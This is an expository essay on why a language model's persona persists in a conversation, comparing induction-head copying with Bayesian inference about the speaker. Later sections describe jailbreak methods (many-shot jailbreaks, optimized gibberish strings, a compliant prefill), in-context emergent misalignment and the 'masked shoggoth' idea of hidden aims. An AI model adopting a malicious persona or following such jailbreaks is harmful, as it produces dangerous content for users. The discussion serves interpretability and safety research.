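# Why a language model's persona persists: copying by induction heads or inference about the speaker

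## What it means for a persona to persist, and the two explanations

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. To generate a passage, the software around the model draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply.

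A language model's context is the text it can process at each step, and its context window is the maximum length of that text. Developers set the model's internal numbers, its weights, by training it to predict a vast body of human writing. The weights don't change while people use the model, so if its behavior changes systematically over a conversation, the cause must be in the context. When examples in the context cause such a change, researchers call it in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of French words with their English translations, followed by one more French word, supplies the English without being told to translate. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as the ability to "carry on in the same vein", and they base their account of how models play characters on it.

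A language model brings information forward from earlier text through its attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier position a weight, then gathers information mainly from the positions with high weights. A large model has many heads arranged in layers, so heads in later layers can use what heads in earlier layers have gathered. Heads differ in what they pick out, and much of the argument over personas is about which heads make a persona persist.

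A persona is the character a model writes as, with the traits, values, knowledge and manner that show in its output. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the latent characteristics that stay constant across one speaker's documents. Style can vary within a persona. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, as long as their values stay the same. What they do then depends on both the persona and the situation. A persona persists if, once it has appeared in the context, it tends to continue in later output. Developers give chat models a default persona, the helpful assistant, in a further round of training, so any other persona persists only if the model doesn't return to that default.

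### How a reply becomes input

Each time a chat program needs a new reply, it normally gives the model the whole transcript, including the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. If the model gives one bad-tempered answer, perhaps only by chance in sampling, that answer becomes part of the input for the next one. This makes a second bad-tempered answer more likely, and the second makes a third more likely still.

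The process needs no memory outside the transcript. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the model generates that last answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The transcript narrowed the possibilities, but the model never settled on an object. They argue that a character takes shape in the same way.

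In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to check that the content of old replies matters, not merely the length of the transcript. An automated judge flagged about 14 per cent of 729 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as spoiled by something carried over from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, unsuitable code or a task the user had already left behind. For the three most common kinds of fault, 96 cases in all, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length and generated the answers again. The judge found none of the faults in the new answers. Some of that drop may be chance, since a fault may not recur when an answer is regenerated, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 96 to zero. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) documents a similar effect in reasoning, where models keep relying on earlier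 steps even after new instructions have made them obsolete.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a case closer to a persona than carried-over code. It involves Paul, an always-on software agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Paul's character came from the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. Fraile Navarro removed that block and left the transcript in place. When the transcript held a rich exchange in Paul's character with a human, the model kept up the persona in all 20 sessions. When a single automated status check replaced that exchange, the model failed in some way in all 10 sessions, and in 8 of them it treated Paul as somebody else. The study covers one model and a small number of sessions, but it shows that a transcript can carry a persona by itself, at least for a while. It doesn't show how,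 because the rich exchange contained phrases of Paul's to copy and was also good evidence that Paul was speaking.

### Three curt replies about money

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether to open the savings account that her bank is advertising, and it answers, "Sure. Somebody has to pay for the adverts." She asks whether to hire a financial adviser. "Sure. His boat won't buy itself." She asks about a credit card that promises cash back. "Sure. Banks love giving money away." Then she changes the subject and asks how to help a close friend who has just learned that she has cancer.

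With a blank transcript, a chat model would probably give a long, sympathetic answer, but after these three replies its next one is likely to be short. Why do the earlier replies have this effect?

One answer is that attention heads copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever token followed it there. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head favours "sat on the mat". They went on to propose that these induction heads, perhaps in a looser form that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. Their evidence for this was strong in small models and mainly correlational in large ones, and their claim covers personas only by extension. There is newer evidence that points the same way. Wan,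 Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked at models working through tasks over many turns and found that the tenth token of a new reply, say, draws disproportionately on tokens near the tenth place in earlier replies. They take this as a sign that models imitate their own past replies as if someone had supplied them as examples. Attention of that shape could carry over length and layout along with words. In the money conversation, each reply opened with "Sure" and stopped after two short sentences, and a model that copies would do the same again. (Attention weights show where a head gathers information, though. They don't establish what the model does with it.)

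The other explanation is that the model infers who is speaking. Models train on text written by people, and what an author has already written is a guide to what comes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model can therefore infer properties of the person likely to have produced the text so far, and use them to predict the next words. Suppose a sentence begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes that they are, so a plausible ending requires some guess about what else such a believer would believe. The model's estimate of the speaker can shift with each new token. In the current form of the idea, from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a chat model simulates a character called the Assistant, and what the Assistant says is evidence about what sort of character it is. Three sneers at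 banks make it more probable that this Assistant is a cynic of few words, so the model should predict that its answers about illness will also be brief and cynical.

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a reply that has opened with "Sure, here's instructions" after a harmful request. They argue that the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues the reply to match. The instructions need not appear earlier in the conversation, so literal copying doesn't explain this well. But the example is limited evidence for inference about the speaker, because those words usually precede instructions in ordinary text, and a model could have learned that regularity without any notion of a speaker. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

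The view also has a weak and a strong version. Shanahan and colleagues find it useful to describe a model's behaviour in terms of characters, but take no position on whether anything inside the model represents them. Andreas makes the stronger claim that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a speaker's beliefs and aims, and that these representations affect what the model writes. Only the strong version competes with copying, because the weak one could fairly describe a model that did nothing but copy.

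A model might also copy meanings, a third possibility between literal copying and inference about the speaker. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified "concept induction heads", which copy whole words as units of meaning and help with tasks such as translation. These work alongside the heads that copy token by token. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in a model and asked it to repeat a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. So a model that uses new words has not necessarily formed a view of the speaker. It may have copied the idea that "institutions are after your money" from the first three replies and reworded it, without representing anyone who holds that opinion.

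### Wording, style and traits

The wording could carry over into the answer about the friend. "Sure. Somebody has to pay for the hospital" repeats an opening and most of a sentence, which literal copying explains directly. Speaker inference could also explain it, since real people have pet phrases and a good imitation would include them.

The persona's style could also persist alone, as in the reply "Ask her what she needs this week. Then do it." This answer is as short as the others but not bitter. This outcome is the least informative because a model would stop after two sentences whether it was copying the layout of earlier replies or had inferred a terse speaker.

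Or it could be a trait, a disposition that produces new behaviour in a new situation. For example, the persona might reply, "Visit her in March. The people crying loudest today will have stopped calling by then." This answer doesn't mention money or reuse any of the earlier phrasing, and it applies a low opinion of human motives to friendship, a subject absent from the first three replies. Speaker inference gives a reason to expect such an answer, but literal copying does not. Researchers call behaviour "held-out" when it belongs to the persona but appears nowhere in the context.

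Concept copying makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. "Go with her to the clinic. They'll bill her for the tissues" uses new words on a new subject but repeats the earlier thought about greedy institutions. If a head can copy a meaning as broad as "people are selfish", copying could explain the remark about March too. The clearest evidence for a represented speaker would be two behaviours that share no meaning and go together only because the same sort of person does both. Marks and colleagues mention an example from training, in which models that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states. The two behaviours are connected only because a nineteenth-century speaker would do both. That result came from changing a model's weights, however, and a few lines of context may not have the same effect.

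A kind answer about the friend would not refute speaker inference. Under Minder and colleagues' definition, behaviour depends on the situation as well as the persona. Plenty of people who sneer at banks are gentle with the sick, and the model might have inferred such a person. Speaker inference is therefore harder to refute than copying, and an experiment has to use held-out behaviours that the inferred speaker would very probably show.

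### Why the mechanism matters

A developer who wants to get rid of the cynical persona needs to know why it persists. If the model is literally copying earlier text, then stripping repeated phrases from the transcript, or lowering the probability of tokens that have just occurred, should make the cynicism fade. If the model has instead inferred that the speaker is a cynic, these fixes do very little, because the three replies would still be cynical if they were worded differently.

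Huang and colleagues tested a stronger remedy, which replaces each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. The models' answers were often as good as or better than those they gave with the full transcript. The study did not test for personas, and the method might work less well against them, because a summary recording that the assistant mocked the idea of hiring an adviser removes the wording but keeps the evidence about who was talking. Leaving out the old replies altogether should work under either explanation, but it would also remove anything in them that the user still needs.

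Fraile Navarro's experiments give a reason not to judge the result by how the replies sound. When the agent had lost its persona, a blunt correction from the user restored ordinary conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents whom the user was talking to. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose system prompt had stayed in place. Paul was a persona people wanted, but replies could also mislead about an unwanted one, so a polite reply about a sick friend would be weak evidence that the cynic had gone.

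The question matters for safety when the persona is harmful. Researchers have found that putting a few harmful answers on a narrow subject in the context can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call in-context emergent misalignment. If the model were copying literally, its harmful answers would stay close to the examples, whereas if it inferred a malicious speaker, it could give harmful answers on any subject. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in susceptible models, the harm spreads more when the prompt frames the harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it frames them as evidence to consult. A filter that looked only for the harmful phrases would not distinguish between the two prompts.

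## How induction heads copy earlier text

Copying a continuation from earlier text takes at least two attention heads in different layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the heads do this. They used models with two layers of attention heads and little else, so they could trace the computation through the weights.

An attention head sets its weights by comparing lists of numbers. The current position has a query, which roughly describes what information would be useful there, and each position in the text so far has a key, which describes the information available at that position. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. Each position also has a third list, the value. The head sums the values in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the information at the current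 position.

In the text "My bank loves fees. My bank", where each word and punctuation mark is treated as one token, the model has to predict what follows the second "bank". A head that searched for earlier copies of "bank" would find only the same word at position 2. The useful word, "loves", is at position 3, but nothing about it by itself connects it with "bank". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the need for two layers to this missing connection, because the two positions share no information until an earlier head transfers some.

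Researchers call that earlier head a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token one place back and stores that token's identity at the current position.

| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Matches a query for "bank"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My | none | no |
| 2 | bank | came after "My" | no |
| 3 | loves | came after "bank" | yes |
| 4 | fees | came after "loves" | no |
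| 5 | . | came after "fees" | no |
| 6 | My | came after "." | no |
| 7 | bank | came after "My" | no |

The induction head is in a later layer, so its keys can include these notes. At position 7 its query amounts to "came after 'bank'", which matches the key at position 3, so the head puts most of its attention weight there. The word "loves" doesn't affect the match, but the head then collects the value at position 3 and raises the logit of "loves", the raw score from which the model computes that token's probability. Other parts of the model add to the same scores, so "loves" becomes more likely but not certain. If the model does write "loves", the head attends to position 4 on the next step and raises the logit of "fees", and continuing this way can lead the model to repeat the whole sentence.

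If the current token has no earlier match, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. The rule also works for words that don't normally occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still found the correct next tokens.

More than one circuit can produce an induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, where the first head passes on the position of the earlier "bank" and the induction head attends to the position after it. They defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, regardless of the circuit, because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse.

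### Two scores for finding induction heads

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. In its simplest form, a researcher shows the model n random tokens and then the same n tokens again. The i-th token of the second copy stands at position n + i, and an ideal induction head would attend from there to position i + 1, just after that token's first occurrence. If a(t, s) is the share of its attention that the head gives from position t to position s, then

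prefix-matching score = (1/n) × [a(n+1, 2) + a(n+2, 3) + … + a(2n, n+1)].

A head scores 1 if it always attends to the successor, the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and 0 if it never does. Olsson and colleagues repeated a series of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the score across ten such sequences. The tokens have to be random because in ordinary text a head could find the right word merely by favouring plausible next words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses this score and distinguishes it from the score for function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

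The copying score measures how strongly a head's output favors the token the head is attending to. It is that token's share of the total amount by which the output raises the logits of the tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

A head can score high on prefix matching and low on copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head involved in translation that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Their larger models also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, so these heads did not promote the continuation they had found. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prefix-matching score is enough, because nearly all heads copy to some extent and the copying score separates them poorly. That may be reasonable for locating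 induction heads, but it is risky for explaining a persona, because a head with a high prefix-matching score may find the earlier continuation without repeating it.

### What Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of in-context learning these heads explain. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at two places in a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. Their score is

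loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. In trained models the difference was about 0.4 in favour of the 500th token. On the natural-log scale they used, that means the model typically gave the correct token about one and a half times the probability at the later position.

Researchers followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the advantage in predicting a later token over an earlier one was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared over the same period. One-layer models can't form the circuit, and they developed no induction heads and little of the advantage. The researchers then altered some one-layer models so that each position's key was mixed with the previous position's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. These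 models did develop the advantage.

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means disabling a component to see what depends on it. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The result was similar but less clear in small models that also had MLP layers, which process each position separately, because those layers can interact with the heads in ways that a simple ablation doesn't isolate. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so their argument there rested on timing, resemblance to the small models and a few examples of individual heads. They acknowledged that other circuits combining several heads might form at the same moment and account for much of the in-context learning. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes induction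 in larger models as more complex but based on the same core principle.

Induction heads could explain the whole score without explaining personas. The score measures how much easier text becomes to predict, for any reason, and much of the improvement came from repeated names. As the heads formed, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. The score was also about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one. A two-layer model presumably can't sustain much of a character, so the score probably misses whatever lets a large model do it.

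### When a word has had several continuations

The "Mrs Potter" mistake leaves open what an induction head does when the evidence conflicts. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

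In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested induction heads on sequences where the same token can have different successors. They fixed several orders for a small set of random tokens, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and strung these chunks together in random succession. Here c is followed by a in the second chunk and by b in the third, so a head that gave equal weight to every past successor of c would be little use for predicting the next token. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers, but not those in earlier layers, gradually came to attend to successors from chunks with the same order as the current one.

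The researchers then disabled all the induction heads. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This is causal evidence from models much larger than those Olsson and colleagues could test by ablation, but the sequences contained nothing to learn except repetition.

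Other heads, which Saanum and colleagues call context matching heads, supply the information about which chunk is which. They carry forward traces of the preceding tokens. A simple classifier using the output of the best ones could detect with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether a chunk had the same order as the one before it. When the researchers disabled one of these heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to past successors but almost completely stopped favouring the right ones.

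The study also tested ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions both Stephen Hawking and Stephen King, then has the narrator say that he felt like reading fiction, so he read Stephen. In such prompts, the later, adaptive heads attended more to the correct name, in this case King, while the earlier heads did not. This part of the study only measured attention, so it doesn't establish that these heads determined the model's answer.

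*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found similar selectivity in the language model Mistral-7B as it read passages from four novels. A position that followed a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match. The paper also compared 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word with a rule that selects the occurrence preceded by the longest run of matching tokens. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the token just before the occurrence the heads selected usually differed from the token just before the current word. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from "to tell the coach", earlier in the same scene. So the heads' selection depended on something about the content.

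In the same novels, the classic induction target, the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, received only 1.7 per cent of attention. This figure excludes attention to tokens such as the first, where heads direct it when they are contributing nothing to the output. A small share of attention can still have a large effect on one word, and Oskin did not disable any heads to test for this. But the figure is a reason to doubt that everything a model carries forward from earlier prose passes through this circuit.

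### Matching by similarity

An induction head can also respond to a cue that only resembles the earlier one. Olsson and colleagues write the exact rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], and the looser one as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. Their translation head followed this pattern on a sentence given in English, French and German. While the model processed the sentence in one language, the head attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation came next.

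Another of their heads sorted lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even though the words varied. Both heads also qualified as induction heads on random tokens, so exact copying may be a special case of what they do.

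Heads can match text by sound as well as meaning. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a poetry head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and attributes the match to the vowel sound at the end of the line. Even in small models, induction heads match more than identical tokens. In a replication published alongside the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with a rule that recognised only exact matches of one token. The rule recovered about 65 per cent of the performance lost when a head was disabled. Adding exact matches of two tokens recovered another 10 per cent.

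Matching words by similar meaning seems to work less well over long distances. Oskin planted items in long documents and asked Mistral-7B about them. When the question used the item's exact word, the model answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away. When the question only described the item, as "pet" describes a cat, the model did as well from 1,000 tokens away but was almost never right from 32,000.

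### What copying predicts for a persona

A strict copying head boosts a word v at position t in proportion to the sum of the attention weights a(t, s) over the earlier positions s that hold v. If v has not appeared in the context, the boost is zero.

In the invented conversation about money, the same marker opens every assistant turn, and "Sure" has followed it three times. Induction heads would therefore strongly boost "Sure", and then the full stop after it. The next token is less clear, because in the assistant's replies a full stop has been followed once each by "Somebody", "His" and "Banks", and three times by the end of the reply. A head that matched only the full stop and weighted all six cases equally would put half its attention on ending the reply right after "Sure." A head that matched "Sure" and the full stop together would attend only to the three sentence openings. Strict copying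 therefore predicts a strong return of catchphrases, and also of the two-sentence layout if the heads weight longer matches more heavily, as Oskin found they do.

The effect should also depend on wording that matches earlier text. If a developer made the next reply open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", the head would find no earlier copy of those words, so it would not copy from "Sure. Somebody has to pay". Rewording the three replies so that they shared no phrases should also weaken the persona.

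Strict copying does not predict the remark about visiting the friend in March. The words "March", "crying" and "loudest" don't appear in the transcript, so copying gives them no boost. The rest of the model could still produce them, and copying might help indirectly. Once an induction head has supplied "Sure." as the first word of an answer about cancer, the model is continuing a reply that already sounds callous, and in human writing more callousness often follows. An experiment can rule out this indirect effect by giving every reply the same neutral opening.

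These predictions become weaker as the matching becomes looser. Heads that use context to choose which earlier successor to copy still reproduce words from the transcript, so they give no new reason to expect the remark about March. But they might not copy the catchphrases when the question is about illness, because the context differs from that of the questions about money. A reply without "Sure" would then no longer be evidence against copying.

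If the cue only has to be similar to earlier text, a match also no longer depends on exact wording. A question about a sick friend and a question about a credit card both ask for advice, and that might be enough for a match. If the output also only has to be similar, as with the translation head or the concept induction heads, the model can repeat earlier ideas in new words. We would then no longer expect rewording the earlier replies to remove the cynicism.

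Matching that was loose enough would also explain the March answer, but the known heads do not match nearly that loosely. They carry over a translated word, a line break after a rhyme, or one of four labels, and it is a guess that similar heads carry over attitudes. Even the loosest copying needs text in the context that resembles the output, so it could not produce a count of 38 states from archaic bird names.

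## How a model could infer who is speaking, and where the predictions differ

To connect archaic bird names with a count of 38 states, a model needs knowledge of nineteenth-century people that it can only have picked up in training. The standard way to write speaker inference, which draws on such knowledge, is as an average over possible speakers:

P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(y | x, s)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation, such as the next reply, and s is a possible speaker. Σₛ means a sum over all possible speakers. P(s | x), the posterior, is the probability that s is speaking, given the text so far. P(y | x, s) is the probability that s would continue with y. A speaker who would almost certainly say y still adds little to the total if the text makes that speaker improbable.

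Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the general idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A training document is usually coherent throughout, so a model predicts it better after inferring what kind of document it is. They argued that a prompt made of several examples triggers the same inference. On a small artificial dataset, both transformers (the networks with attention heads that underlie current language models) and LSTMs (an older design without such heads) learned in context. So this kind of in-context learning doesn't require induction heads, at least on artificial data. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) replaced the document's hidden property with a persona, which gives the formula above.

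### Adding up the evidence

Suppose there are only two candidates, the default assistant d and an unusual speaker u, who might be the cynic from the conversation about money. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(u | x) / P(d | x)] = log [P(u) / P(d)] + Σᵢ log [P(rᵢ | u) / P(rᵢ | d)]

The left side is the log-odds of u against d after the replies r₁, r₂ and so on. When it is zero, the two speakers are equally probable. P(u) and P(d) are the speakers' prior probabilities, before any reply. Each reply adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely u is to give that reply than d is. Adding the terms assumes that, once the speaker is known, one reply doesn't help predict another.

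Suppose u has a prior of 0.01 and each curt reply is three times likelier from u than from d. The odds of u start at 1 to 99, so the natural log odds start at −4.60, and each curt reply adds log 3, or 1.10. Suppose also that u shows some held-out behaviour, such as a sour remark about friendship, with probability 0.8 when the subject comes up, and d with probability 0.05. If p is the posterior for u, the predicted rate of this behaviour is 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p).

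| Replies so far | Log-odds of u | Posterior for u | Predicted rate of the held-out behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 | −3.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −2.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −1.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

After five replies, the inferring model's rate has risen from about 0.06 to 0.58, although none of the replies showed the behaviour. A strict copier's rate would not change, because the replies contain nothing for it to copy. The inferring model's rate can't go above 0.8, however many curt replies there are, because u doesn't always make the remark.

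The numbers are invented, and real models seem to update more slowly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits models' answers with a version of this equation in which the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. A model's own output joins its context (*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, 2023), so a cynical reply generated by chance raises the posterior probability of the cynic as much as one a user planted.

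A reply is evidence about who is speaking only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1, so some replies contribute nothing. If the default assistant would open with "Sure" as often as the cynic, the ratio for that word is 1 and its logarithm is zero, but an induction head would still raise the probability of "Sure".

Choi and Li used the ratio to pick examples. They worked with 99 personas, each with a set of statements that such a person would or wouldn't agree with, and asked models whether each statement was something they would say. For every persona they chose three example statements with the highest value of

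log P(statement | persona) − log P(statement)

and put them before the question. They estimated the first term with a copy of the model that they had trained further on that persona's statements. Llama-2, a model from 2023, gave the persona's answer 65.5 per cent of the time without examples, 79.7 per cent with three random examples and 88.1 per cent with three chosen by the ratio. Choosing by likelihood alone gave only 71.8 per cent.

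This is what we'd expect if the model treats examples as evidence about a speaker, but it only weakly supports that view. The test statements concerned the same trait as the examples, so a model that copied concepts could also have done well. Llama-2 reached 84.6 per cent when given the examples most similar to the question, which should help a model that copies. On two other models, though, similar examples did slightly worse than random ones, and examples chosen by the ratio still did best.

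The prediction can change considerably when there are more than two candidate speakers. Suppose that half of the 0.01 prior belongs to a thorough cynic and half to someone who despises banks but is kind to friends. Both would give the same answers about money, so the five replies raise their probabilities equally, to about 0.36 each. The predicted rate of the sour remark about friendship is then 0.32 instead of 0.58. More replies about money would never raise it above 0.43, because they can't distinguish the two speakers. A test of speaker inference therefore needs examples that rule out the kinder speaker.

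### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole training of a chat model. During pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of documents and, in doing so, learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, the later stage that produces an assistant, then provides evidence about one character, the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, each training example makes characters who would give that answer to that input more probable, and other characters less probable.

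On this account, post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than one fixed character, and the conversation narrows that distribution further. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain "many-shot jailbreaks", which are long prompts filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. After such a prompt, a model often complies with a new harmful request. In their view, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

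They support the parallel between training and context with research on persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Training data can shift a model along these directions, and so can system prompts and examples in the context. The overlap suggests that context does more than supply words to copy. But it does little to distinguish speaker inference from concept copying, because a text full of flattery might activate a representation of flattery whether or not the model attributed it to anyone.

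A result about training shows more clearly that the same words can be stronger or weaker evidence about the speaker, depending on the request. Training a model to put security holes in code that users asked for in good faith can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The model doesn't become broadly malicious if the prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. In the formula, the likelihood ratio is then close to 1, because a helpful assistant is about as likely to write that code as a malicious one. Copying doesn't obviously explain the difference, since the code is the same in both cases. If context works as training does, asking for cynical answers should also make those answers poor evidence that the speaker is a cynic.

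Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, so any goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. At the other, known as the masked shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model has alien aims and only plays the Assistant. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for instance whenever the user seems bored. This would matter for persistence because a persona could then disappear without any evidence against it.

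One of their experiments counts against the purest form of the account. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue. The message offered the model one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, a probability exercise for heads or a plan to poison a city's water for tails, and broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference held across 50 variants with other tasks and with the sides swapped, whereas the model before post-training usually split almost evenly between heads and tails.

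The model expected the user's coin to favour the Assistant, so the Assistant's preferences had affected its predictions of the user's words. A model that kept the speakers separate would have had no basis for this prediction. These preferences came from training, and a persona set up by a few replies may not have the same effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that models fully separate speakers.

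Other cases don't fit any speaker. Researchers have used optimization to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it's hard to see how gibberish could be evidence that the Assistant is someone who would comply. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a bug and say the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. They may be right, but an account that can attribute awkward cases to bugs is hard to refute after the fact, so it needs to make predictions in advance.

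Training could also damage the formula's second factor, P(y | x, s), which holds what the model knows about each speaker. The word "selection" doesn't cover this possibility. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the Assistant's persona from a collapse of the model's ability to keep personas distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while a second training objective holds its imitations of other personas steady. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show that the shift can occur without the collapse. Replies in the context can't change the weights, so such damage is less of a concern there, but it limits how far evidence from training applies to the effect of those replies.

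### Why copying can also be inference

The two explanations answer partly different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished several levels at which one can explain a system. As *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) describes them, the computational level covers the system's goal, its inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. Lower levels cover the system's steps and the machinery that carries them out. In neural networks these lower levels merge, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). The average over speakers belongs to the computational level, while an induction head is a piece of machinery. In Marr's own example, bird flight, the theory of lift and the anatomy of feathers are both correct, and neither replaces the other.

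*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses this distinction to warn that a network whose behaviour agrees with Bayes' rule may only be approximating the right answers by other means, without applying the rule to a list of hypotheses. A curve that matches the worked example would therefore not show that a model stores a posterior for the cynic.

Conversely, a copying circuit can compute an exact Bayesian answer. Researchers have shown this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last one or the last few. Each training sequence comes from a new chain, so the model has to learn that chain's transition probabilities from the sequence itself. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that transformers trained this way form heads that predict the next token from how often each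 token has followed the current one.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, took this further. If the chains are drawn at random in a particular way, with no connection between what follows one context and what follows another, the best possible prediction is

P(m | c) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αV)

Here c is the current context of one or more tokens, N is how often c has occurred before, N(m) is how often the token m came next, and V is the number of possible tokens. The constant α adds α imaginary observations of each token. Suppose there are three possible tokens, α = 1, and c has been followed twice by "a" and never by "b" or "e". The formula gives "a" a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 3), or 0.6, and gives "b" and "e" 0.2 each, whereas pure counting would give "a" a probability of 1.

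Trained transformers matched this predictor using an induction head. Attention to a special marker at the start of the sequence supplied the imaginary observations, much as heads in language models attend to the first token when they find no match. When different contexts shared some patterns, the models also used partial matches, giving more weight to those where more tokens agreed. A single layer of Mamba, a design without attention heads, can compute the same kind of estimate, as shown in work reviewed in *Learning Source Structure* (2026).

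A copying head can be carrying out inference, but only about a source that the model knows from the current text alone. The estimate gives the unseen tokens "b" and "e" the same probability, 0.2, so an estimate of this kind could not identify which unseen behaviour suits a cynic.

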